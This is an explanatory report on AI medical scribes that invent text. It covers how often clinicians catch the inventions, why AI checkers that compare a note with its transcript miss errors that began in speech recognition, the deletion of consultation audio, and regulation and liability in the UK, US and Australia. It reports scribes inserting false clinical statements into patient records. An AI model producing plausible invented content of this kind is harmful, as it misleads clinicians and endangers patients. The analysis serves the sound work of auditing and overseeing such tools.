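Without the recording, anyone who doubts a sentence has to judge it by its wording, their memory of the conversation or other documents. Any of these may expose an invention, but none is reliable, and most people who later use a record never heard the conversation.

### What the wording gives away

Some errors are obvious from the text alone. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, which the clinician changed to 500 mg. At the cardiology clinic in Amsterdam, "plant care" in place of "pantoprazole" was just as easy to spot.

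Other mishearings read normally. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) describes a case in which older speech recognition software wrote "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. In another case, a transcription error about the location of a tumour led to surgery on the wrong site. Neither case involved an invented sentence, but both show that a wrong phrase can harm patients if nobody questions it.

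Fabricated text usually reads normally too, because both programs choose likely words. Topaz said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that AI scribes tend to "fill gaps with plausible-sounding language", which makes errors harder to catch.

Barański and colleagues tested whether unusual wording gives fabrications away in HALAS, their collection of annotated earnings-call clips. They used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words:

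Perplexity = P(text)^(−1/n)

P(text) is the probability that the language model, here GPT-2, assigns to the whole text. If the model gives each word a 1-in-50 chance on average, the perplexity is 50, and odd wording raises it.

The researchers then calculated the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen transcript with fabricated text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. Perplexity scored no more than 0.62, so ranking by perplexity would get at least 38 in 100 such pairs wrong. Judging transcripts by their length worked no better.

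The score was low partly because the models invented stock phrases that would look normal in almost any transcript. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and a newer model might do better. However, the language model that Jasiński and colleagues later tested without a human transcript still did poorly. A full consultation gives a reader more context than a clip of a few seconds. If the patient later says she has taken nothing for her cough, an earlier line about antibiotics will look wrong.

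A mostly accurate transcript can still contain invented text. Barański and colleagues found fabricated text in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25%, which is one wrong word in 16 and close to the benchmark for professional human transcribers. A reader who finds everything else correct may be more willing to trust the invented word.

The annotators who built HALAS could listen to the clips, which made their task much easier. The two people who judged each clip mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even with the audio, the final annotator marked 14% of the examples as inaudible.

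### What reviewers catch

*For the record*, the review of AI scribe research, includes the most encouraging result. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those figures cover speech recognition errors in general, including mishearings that look wrong on the page, so they don't show how well reviewers catch invented sentences.

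*From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, argues that a clinician's sign-off protects patients only if the clinician can recognise errors and does the review. According to the paper, the published evidence measures neither. Studies of similar tasks give a rough idea of what reviewers miss.

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant errors in a draft, because the researchers then know how many there are to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. The rate may differ for visit notes, since a clinician can compare a note with their memory of the visit.

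Physicians did better on MEDEC, another test that Fox and colleagues cite. It uses clinical texts that contain either one wrong statement or none. Two physicians correctly judged whether a text contained an error 81% and 69% of the time, with no source document to check it against. However, the wrong statement replaces a correct one, so it may conflict with the rest of the text. A line about antibiotics added to a note about a cough could be consistent with everything else in the note.

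*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a study in which six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All six physicians worked with that draft. Five removed the false statement, but the least experienced left it in. One error and six readers are too few to establish a detection rate, but the case shows that whether an invention enters the record can depend on who signs the note.

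*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compares AI-written and physician-written summaries of the same hospital stays after residents, who are doctors in training, had edited them. The residents made over 20% fewer edits to the AI versions. Senior doctors then rated the edited versions as equal in overall quality, but they found more invented content in the AI versions, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of the invented content was minor, and they attributed much of it to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

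Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes what appears to be the same study, which covered 100 hospital admissions. William Small, the study's lead author, warned that the software can lead clinicians to believe its text is correct. Automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes, may explain the result. A simpler possibility is that the AI drafts contained more inventions to begin with, and the residents removed the same share from both kinds of summary.

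Reviewers miss errors even when they have the original material in front of them. *CARE* (2026), a study cited by Fox and colleagues, found that clinicians caught 50.4% of the omissions in a text while reading it alongside its source. The study also tested software that marks possible omissions and inventions, and all three clinicians in its trial identified more of the missing facts when they could see the marks. These results concern omissions, which leave nothing on the page to notice, so reviewers may do better with invented sentences.

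### How much clinicians change

Clinicians' edits show how much of a draft enters the record unchanged. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The supplier provided editing figures for 960 of those notes. The physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

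A physician may have read a note and left it unedited. When the physicians assessed 356 of the drafts for the study, they had no concerns about 68% of them, so all 143 unedited notes could have been accurate. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Specialty and personal style probably explain some of that gap, but some physicians may also have checked their drafts more closely than others.

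A clinician has to delete or replace words to remove an invented sentence, but doctors in one emergency department mostly added words. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes by 20 doctors. They added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, so they kept every word of the draft in at least half of the notes. Across all the notes, they deleted 2,274 of the 44,589 words the software wrote.

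Guo and colleagues found evidence that clinicians do correct facts. They compared drafts with final versions in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and counted 1,804 changes, including 393 deletions and 855 replacements. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the edited passages and medicines in 27.3%, while changes of tone or style were much rarer. Clinicians sometimes removed symptoms that nothing in the visit supported. But the researchers chose only edited notes and compared each draft with the final note, not with the conversation, so they could not detect errors that clinicians missed.

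Clinicians have little time to check AI notes for invented sentences. In the primary care trial *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, revising the AI note took an average of 15.2% of the consultation's length, or just over two minutes for a 15-minute appointment. The emergency department researchers estimated that reading all their AI-written text would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds per note. That is enough time for a doctor to check that a note makes sense, but hardly enough to check whether anyone said each sentence.

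But AI drafts don't always shorten the work. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compares AI-assisted and ordinary notes by the same 164 emergency clinicians. Their median active editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 minutes for ordinary ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across the whole study, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note, so they may have used some of the time saved on typing to check the drafts.

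### Does it help that the clinician was there?

Nabla told its critics that a clinician reviewing a note remembers the visit as well as if they were writing the note themselves. If so, the clinician can check the draft from memory, which is as good a safeguard as handwritten notes ever had.

Some of the evidence supports Nabla. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study found invented content in 41 of the 356 drafts they assessed (11.5%), usually on the day of the visit. In nine of those drafts, they gave the invention one of the two highest ratings for potential harm. The errors they reported included a false statement that a patient was taking methadone and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. AI drafts may also let clinicians check notes while their memory is fresher. In the emergency network, clinicians completed AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier, and those for discharged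 patients 6.0 hours earlier.

A doctor who writes her own note records what she remembers, so she would have no reason to mention antibiotics that nobody had discussed. If an AI draft mentions them, then to reject the sentence she has to be confident that the patient never brought them up. She should find it easy to rule out something she would have done herself, such as prescribing aspirin, but harder to rule out a remark the patient might have made in passing.

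The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study also had more help than usual, because they had agreed to assess drafts and a form asked them directly whether the software had made anything up. But they checked the drafts against their memory, not a recording. They would have missed an invention if they wrongly believed the patient had said it, and they could have reported a real remark as invented if they had forgotten it. The median gap between the visit and the assessment was 3.9 hours, long enough for about 15 more 15-minute appointments. For a quarter of the notes, it was more than 21 hours.

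Notes that clinicians write without AI suggest that they don't remember consultations completely. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes from two research collections with transcripts of the same consultations. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half were missing facts, many of which the clinician may have left out on purpose. Others were errors, as when "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. No clinician confirmed these counts, and the models may have been too strict.

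Using a scribe might also weaken the memory that clinicians rely on to review the note. In their editorial *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) suggest that writing notes may help clinicians remember their patients. They cite a non-medical study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who used a language model for a writing task had poorer recall. Whether the same happens to doctors who review a scribe's notes is unknown.

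Nabla is therefore partly right, because a clinician who was present has an advantage in catching errors, especially false statements about their own actions. It is unclear how large that advantage is for plausible remarks attributed to the patient. Researchers could measure it by having clinicians see actors playing patients, adding false sentences to the drafts, and counting how many remain after the clinicians sign off.

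### Readers who were not there

Locums, specialists who receive a referral letter, and lawyers who request the file have no memory of the visit. They also have good reason to trust the note, because a colleague has approved it.

Some later readers are computer programs. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added AI-written content to hospital records that predate language models, then had language models summarise them. The additions included possible diagnoses that nothing in the record supported, written in cautious language. Some of these passed into the summaries, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem. A doctor who reads only the summary is even further from the original conversation. Real records contain a different mix of AI text, so the experiment can't show how often unsupported diagnoses reach summaries in practice.

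The patient was at the appointment and may spot the error, as Rebecca Green did in her urologist's letter. But this only helps if the patient sees the document, understands it and can persuade somebody to change it.

Deaf people who rely on captions have a similar problem even when the sound is available. Burke and Schellmann report that developers also use Whisper for captions. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs the Technology Access Program at Gallaudet University, told them that Deaf and hard-of-hearing people cannot identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text". A hearing viewer may notice a caption that appears while nobody is talking. A deaf viewer might too if the speaker's mouth is visible, but not if the camera is showing a slide.

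### Three words in a twelve-second pause

Suppose the patient with the cough tells her doctor, "The walk-in clinic saw me on Friday." The doctor reads her file in silence for 12 seconds, during which the speech recogniser writes "Started on antibiotics." Then the doctor asks about fever. The language model summarises the transcript as "Seen at walk-in clinic on Friday and started on antibiotics."

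The doctor signs the note. Ten days later the patient is still coughing, and a colleague who sees her may conclude that the antibiotics failed and prescribe stronger ones, although the patient never took any.

The table shows which checks could expose the sentence, depending on what is left.

| Check | Audio, transcript and note | Transcript and note | Note only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen to the pause | Exposes it | Impossible | Impossible |
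| Run speech recognition again | Probably exposes it | Impossible | Impossible |
| Compare the note with the transcript | Misses it | Misses it | Impossible |
| Ask the doctor or the patient | May expose it | May expose it | May expose it |
| Look for a prescription | May expose it | May expose it | May expose it |

Only listening to the recording can show directly that nobody spoke the sentence. This takes a few seconds if the transcript has time stamps and somebody already doubts the sentence. If nobody doubts it, finding the error means playing back the whole appointment.

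Running the same recogniser again often exposes fabricated text, because it tends to change between runs, as it did in the 2024 study, but this check fails if the same words come back. A different company's recogniser would be a more independent check, though not a fully independent one, because the models in HALAS shared many stock phrases. A second model could easily invent the same "okay" but is unlikely to invent the same course of antibiotics. Detectors that look for signs of fabrication in the decoder's internal numbers also need the audio, unless the software saved those numbers during the visit.

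A missing prescription would raise doubts but might not prove that the sentence was invented. The note implies that the walk-in clinic supplied the antibiotics, so the doctor's own prescribing system would have no record of them whether or not the patient received them. Someone would have to contact the clinic or a pharmacy.

A supplier could keep some evidence of the pause after deleting the audio by running voice activity detection during the visit and saving the times at which it detected speech. That log would contain none of the patient's words, but it would show that the program had detected no voice when "Started on antibiotics" appeared. It would be weaker evidence than the recording because voice detection programs also make mistakes.

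The transcript would be far more useful for catching the error if the language model had invented the antibiotics. The transcript would go straight from the walk-in clinic to the question about fever, so anyone who compared it with the note would see that the note's sentence about antibiotics had no source. If only the note survived, nobody could tell which program had made the mistake.

### Checking the note against the transcript

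Several companies use software to compare notes with transcripts. Nabla, for example, has described splitting a note into single facts and looking for each one in the transcript. Such checks can work very well for errors made by the language model. Fox and colleagues gave AI models notes with a single known error and asked them to score each note. A model from Google's Gemini family flagged 90.9% of the notes with an added or altered statement and only 2.1% of the correct ones. Given the same instructions, a GPT model flagged 58.7% and 5.7%, respectively.

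Even a perfect checker of this kind would approve "started on antibiotics", because it compares the note with a transcript that already contains those invented words. Fox and colleagues could find errors that began in speech recognition in their earlier audit of three scribes because they had separate transcripts of the consultations. A clinic normally has only the transcript that the scribe produced.

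Links between the note and the transcript have the same weakness. Topaz and colleagues mention Amazon's HealthScribe, which links its output to the relevant part of the transcript so that readers can check it. A doctor who followed the link for the antibiotics would find the words there and probably feel reassured.

Software that looks for omissions could even flag a correct note as incomplete. The methods that worked best for Fox and colleagues list the facts in the transcript and then check that each appears in the note. If the doctor deleted the invented antibiotics from the note, such a program might report a missing medicine.

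Once an error is in the patient's record, it can also make the same error look supported in a later note. Nabla's check accepts support from the patient's existing record as well as from the transcript, and after the sign-off that record includes the invented antibiotics. If the draft for the next visit mentions "recent antibiotics", the software can find support for the phrase even if nobody mentioned antibiotics that day.

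An automatic checker sometimes notices a transcript error that is strange enough. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compared the verdicts of AI checkers with clinicians' labels and examined 75 apparent false alarms. Six came from errors in speech recognition or speaker identification. One of these was a 4 mg dose of Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid. That dose does not exist and may have been a mishearing of 40 mg. The researchers counted the six as false alarms because the model that wrote the note had not caused the errors, though the Lasix alarm would have been useful for a patient. But a checker has no such reason to question an invented mention of antibiotics for a cough, because it sounds plausible.

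### Why few complaints prove little

Companies also rely on complaints, but the number of complaints depends on more than the number of inventions:

Complaints = visits × share with an invention × share noticed × share reported

Suppose an AI scribe invents a sentence in 2% of a million visits, and clinicians notice a quarter of these sentences and report one in 50 of those they notice. The scribe's maker receives 100 complaints, and 15,000 invented sentences go unnoticed. Now suppose another scribe invents a sentence in only 0.5% of a million visits, but the sentences are so odd that clinicians notice them all. If clinicians again report one in 50, its maker also receives 100 complaints, even though no invented sentence goes unnoticed.

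These numbers are made up, but they show why a fall in complaints after an update is hard to interpret. The software may be inventing fewer sentences, or the sentences it invents may be more believable.

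## Why is the audio deleted, and what do the rules require?

Many suppliers delete the recording of a consultation before the doctor has read the draft note, mainly to protect patients' privacy. In England, official guidance lets hospitals delete the recording once the doctor has approved the note.

### The case for deleting recordings

A microphone in a consulting room picks up much more than a doctor would write down, such as a patient talking about an affair or a relative arguing in the background. *Off the Record* (2026), a report on AI scribes by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, warns that companies could use such material for commercial analysis or insurance profiling. The group also quotes Megan Prictor, a University of Melbourne academic, who points out that stored patient data is vulnerable to hacking. Deleting a recording prevents it from being exposed in a later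 breach of the supplier's systems.

Patients' willingness to use a scribe may depend on what happens to their data. O'Kane and colleagues describe research in which 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a longer one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Because the longer explanation covered both topics, the drop doesn't show how many patients would have consented if the company had promised to delete the audio. Some patients said they would censor themselves while a scribe was running, which could do more harm than an occasional invented sentence because a doctor can't treat a problem that the patient never mentions.

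Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker, told Burke and Schellmann that she had refused to let John Muir Health, a health network, share the audio of her child's appointment with companies including Microsoft. She didn't want technology companies to have recordings of such intimate conversations. A spokesman for the network said it complies with privacy laws.

Keeping audio also creates legal duties. Patients in the UK can ask for a copy of any recording a hospital still holds, and NHS England tells hospitals to be ready to supply it within a month. A recording could also become evidence in a negligence claim, where it might prove whether a doctor gave a warning that the note leaves out.

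Nabla considered storing every recording so that people could check its notes later. It decided against this after "overwhelming feedback from our community of clinicians", but gives no figures and doesn't say what it asked them. Clinicians have their own reasons not to want a permanent recording of what they say at work, so their views may differ from their patients'.

### What deletion costs

William Saunders, the former OpenAI engineer, argued against deleting the audio: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." His objection is strongest when a supplier deletes the audio before the doctor reads the draft, because nobody has been able to compare the two. Keeping the audio until the doctor signs the draft, often within hours, would add little to the risk of a breach.

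Deleting the audio also protects privacy less than it seems to, because the transcript contains nearly everything private that the patient said. Nabla normally keeps transcripts for 14 days after it deletes the audio, and anyone who stole one would learn about the affair without the recording. Deletion also doesn't help patients who object to being recorded at all, or to a company receiving the recording, as Bauer-Kahan did.

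False entries can also harm a patient's reputation. A letter from Rebecca Green's urologist mentioned psychedelic mushrooms, and a recording of her appointment could have shown whether anyone had talked about them.

### How long suppliers keep recordings

The periods that suppliers give in their own documents vary widely.

| Organisation | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla | Not stored by default | Normally 14 days |
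| Microsoft (Dragon Copilot) | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days |
| NHS England's advice to hospitals | Can go after sign-off | Can go after sign-off |

Most makers of AI scribes say they delete audio immediately after transcribing it, according to AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’*. The recording would then be gone before the doctor started checking the note, which is earlier than envisaged in NHS England's guidance.

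Outsiders have trouble finding out what suppliers do. Digital Rights Watch wrote to seven companies, including Nabla, asking about their data protection, their AI models and any plans for diagnostic features. Only Heidi Health and Silknote replied. The group also reviewed the companies' data practices and found them unclear and widely varied.

In England, the hospital or practice should decide how long to keep the data. NHS England expects it to act as the data controller, which is legally responsible for how a supplier handles patients' information, and to give the supplier clear storage instructions. NHS England also advises buyers to ask how long a product keeps each type of data for review and audit. A hospital needs to know this before signing a contract, because it can't instruct a supplier to keep a recording that the software never stores.

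### What patients can ask for

Under NHS England's guidance, only the approved summary becomes part of the medical record. But a recording is still information about the patient while it exists, so the patient has rights over it.

A patient can ask for copies of the recording, the transcript and the note, and the hospital must then pause any deletion. If she thinks an entry is wrong, she can ask the hospital to correct it. She can also ask for a restriction, which stops the hospital from using or deleting the data until it has considered her request.

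These rights could help a patient challenge an invented sentence, but often the recording will already be gone. Suppose the patient with the cough reads her record a week after her appointment and finds that she was "started on antibiotics". If the doctor signed the note on the day of the appointment and the software then deleted the recording, the hospital has no audio to copy or restrict. She can still ask for a correction, but her only evidence against the signed note is her own account.

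NHS England also expects the organisation to correct any other records where someone has saved the false information. A hospital that keeps a recording or transcript for longer doesn't have to edit it, but must make clear which information is wrong. Otherwise, someone could generate a new summary from the faulty transcript and put the antibiotics back in the record.

Patients can't always have an entry erased. In the UK, the right to erasure may not apply to information that an organisation uses for diagnosis or care. Australia's privacy law has no right to erasure, but Digital Rights Watch wants the country to introduce one.

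### When a scribe counts as a medical device

Medical device law places duties on the manufacturer as well as the doctor. In Great Britain, for example, manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

On 29 July 2026, the MHRA decided that many AI scribes fall outside these rules. A product is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Products intended to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests by themselves, are medical devices.

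Two of the nine examples in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) describe scribes with identical functions, but only one is a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The regulator judges a product by the purpose its maker gives it in instructions, labels and advertising, so a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product if the maker promotes it for diagnosis elsewhere.

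The MHRA calls hallucination a well-known behaviour of generative AI and expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design before they rely on warnings. But it says that an unintended output does not necessarily give a product a new purpose. As a result, a scribe designed to suggest sensible diagnoses is a medical device, but one that invents a diagnosis by mistake may not be.

The decision relaxed the previous position. According to Digital Rights Watch, NHS England had required in June 2025 that every scribe that writes summaries have at least Class 1 device status, the lowest level. In its report of 28 July 2026, the campaign group praised this approach as stronger than Australia's. The MHRA published its new guidance the next day.

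BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argued that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians objected that responsibility would fall on clinicians and hospital trusts instead of being shared under device rules. It also warned that the MHRA might treat similar products differently because of their marketing.

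Other safety requirements still apply in England. Suppliers must meet an NHS clinical safety standard, and NHS England tells hospitals to keep a log of hazards and audit their clinical documentation. NHS England also maintains a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. It makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, and it doesn't endorse any supplier.

Stanciuc reports that the health service in England uses 27 different scribes. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced an investigation on 6 August, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

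It is less clear whether the United States regulates AI scribes as medical devices. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has previously described some clinical documentation software as administrative support. A scribe that only writes notes would therefore probably not be regulated as a device. But the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software doesn't directly address documentation assistants, as the law firm Frier Levitt notes.

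One example in that guidance suggests that the FDA may be more lenient than the MHRA. Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) describes software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and recommends a specific diagnosis. The FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules if the software doesn't analyse the images, relies only on accepted sources and keeps a professional involved. The MHRA's examples of medical devices include a tool that drafts reports and suggests diagnoses.

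On 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. In November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds of responses. The consultation concerns medical devices, so it may not settle the rules for scribes that the FDA considers administrative.

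Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), makes a similar distinction to the MHRA's. It doesn't regulate scribes that only transcribe or summarise, but it requires suppliers to register any scribe that meets the definition of a medical device, unless an exemption applies. In August 2026, after a year of discussions with suppliers, the TGA announced it would take action against suppliers with unregistered devices, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

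*AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the TGA examined 12 products and found that eight had functions that made them medical devices. No supplier had registered its product, and suppliers had relied on standard disclaimers instead. Enforcement could bring those eight under device rules, or their makers could remove the diagnostic features. If the makers removed those features, the scribes could keep producing fabricated text in ordinary summaries without being regulated by the TGA.

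Digital Rights Watch wants the TGA to register AI scribes as medical devices and wants suppliers, practices and clinicians to share responsibility for errors. The share of Australian GPs who use a scribe rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025.

### Who answers for a false entry

NHS England holds the clinician accountable for the note, so the clinician is usually the first to answer for it. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a July letter to NHS leaders, NHS England and the MHRA repeated that users must review and approve the output before anyone relies on it for care. *Transforming Healthcare* (2025), by the law firm Kennedys, makes clear that doctors' duty to keep accurate records is older than AI scribes.

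The hospital or practice may still have to pay. It owes patients a duty of care that it can't hand over to a supplier. NHS England warns that liability may default to the hospital trust if nobody can identify another responsible party, or if the supplier lacks enough insurance. The trust could then sue the supplier, and its chances would depend partly on their contract. NHS England calls this area of law "largely uncharted", with few decided cases.

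Deleting the recording and the first draft could make a claim against the supplier harder to prove, because the trust would need to show that the software, not the doctor, added the invented antibiotics.

Australian GPs told Digital Rights Watch that their insurers wouldn't cover malpractice caused by a scribe's errors. But one GP it quoted described a milder warning, that a scribe's error would be "no defence", and admitted not having read it in detail. Under the milder warning, the doctor would be liable but the insurer might still pay, whereas a doctor whose policy excludes such errors may have to pay personally.

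Digital Rights Watch also describes two California lawsuits about recording patients without their consent. In one, patients accuse two healthcare organisations of letting an AI tool record their appointments and send the audio to an outside company without their knowledge.

In the other, a patient alleges that one of Southern California's largest health systems secretly recorded him. He later found documentation in his patient portal stating that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it, which he says is false. The statement might be standard wording that the clinic adds to every note, or the scribe might have written it. If the recording survives and covers the start of the visit, it might be his best evidence, because it could show whether anyone asked for his consent.

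### Alternatives to deleting everything

Hospitals don't have to choose between deleting every recording at once and keeping them all forever. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Who could check a doubtful sentence against the audio? | How much audio remains? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after transcription | Nobody | None |
| Delete after sign-off, with links from the note | The doctor, before signing | Visits awaiting sign-off |
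| Keep for 14 days | Anyone with access who doubts it in time | The last 14 days of visits |
| Keep a random sample with consent | Auditors, for the sampled visits | The sampled visits |

Doctors could check a draft note much faster if each sentence linked to the matching moment in the recording. If a note has 25 sentences and each link plays ten seconds of audio, checking them all would take just over four minutes, while replaying the whole visit would take 15. Checking only six sentences about medicines, allergies and test results would take a minute. The link from "Started on antibiotics", which the software invented during a silence, would play that silence.

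The links have to lead to the audio, because the transcript contains the same invented words as the note. They could also mislead if one sentence in the note combines several remarks, as the one about the walk-in clinic and the antibiotics does. If the link played only the patient's remark about the clinic, the doctor might assume the rest was right too. Links also don't show what a note leaves out.

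This method is compatible with strict deletion, since the software could erase the audio as soon as the doctor signs. But it wouldn't help a patient or colleague who doubts the note later. For that, the hospital would have to keep recordings for longer, and the number at risk in a breach grows with the time:

Recordings held = visits per day × days kept

A clinic with 200 visits a day would hold 2,800 recordings if it kept them for 14 days, 18,000 for 90 days and 73,000 for a year. In the example, the colleague sees the coughing patient after ten days, so a 14-day limit would be long enough to check the antibiotics. It would be too short for a patient whose letter arrived after three weeks. The clinic could start the 14 days when the patient receives the note, which would also give her time to request a copy of the recording.

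NHS England's guidance allows organisations to keep recordings to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital that wanted to keep every recording in case a patient disputes a note would probably need to justify that separately, because it is a different purpose.

### Auditing a sample

To find out how often a scribe invents text, a hospital could keep recordings from a random sample of visits, with the patients' consent, and have someone compare them with the notes. If p is the share of visits with fabricated text and the hospital audits n visits, then:

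Chance of seeing at least one fabrication = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the scribe puts fabricated text in 1 visit in 200, so p is 0.005. Each visit has a 99.5% chance of being free of it, and the chance that all n visits are free of it is 0.995^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fabrication, that figure has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The hospital would therefore have to audit 598 visits. Rarer fabrications require larger samples.

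| Visits with fabricated text | Visits to audit for a 95% chance of seeing one | Audio, at 15 minutes a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 hours |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 749 hours |

If 1 in 200 visits led to a fabrication, an audit of 20 visits would have only a 10% chance of including one, so a hospital that found none would have learned very little. An audit of 100 visits would have a 39% chance.

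If the hospital audits 598 visits and finds no fabrications, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 200. If it finds one, it knows that the scribe can invent text, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 24,000 visits to 1 in 110.

These figures assume that the auditors notice every fabrication in the visits they check. If they noticed only half, the hospital would need to check 1,197 visits to have the same chance of finding one. Listening to 150 hours of audio would take one person four working weeks, and a tired auditor may miss fabrications. A large hospital could share the work among several people. NHS England advises organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

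The hospital would also have to ask more than 598 patients, because some would refuse. If 55.3% agreed, as in the research where data storage was explained in detail, it would need to ask about 1,080. That research measured consent to the scribe itself, so the share who would agree to an audit might differ. Patients who refuse may also have more sensitive conversations, and the audit would reveal little about how the scribe handles those.

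Nabla has an option to store individual recordings, but the sample wouldn't be random if clinicians chose the visits. They might avoid the noisy or difficult appointments in which the software is most likely to fail. The hospital would need to select visits at random from every clinic that uses the scribe, before the appointments take place.

An audit also covers only the software version the hospital tested. After a major update, a hospital that wanted the same assurance would have to audit another 598 visits. In their July letter, NHS England and the MHRA asked hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when a supplier updates its AI model.
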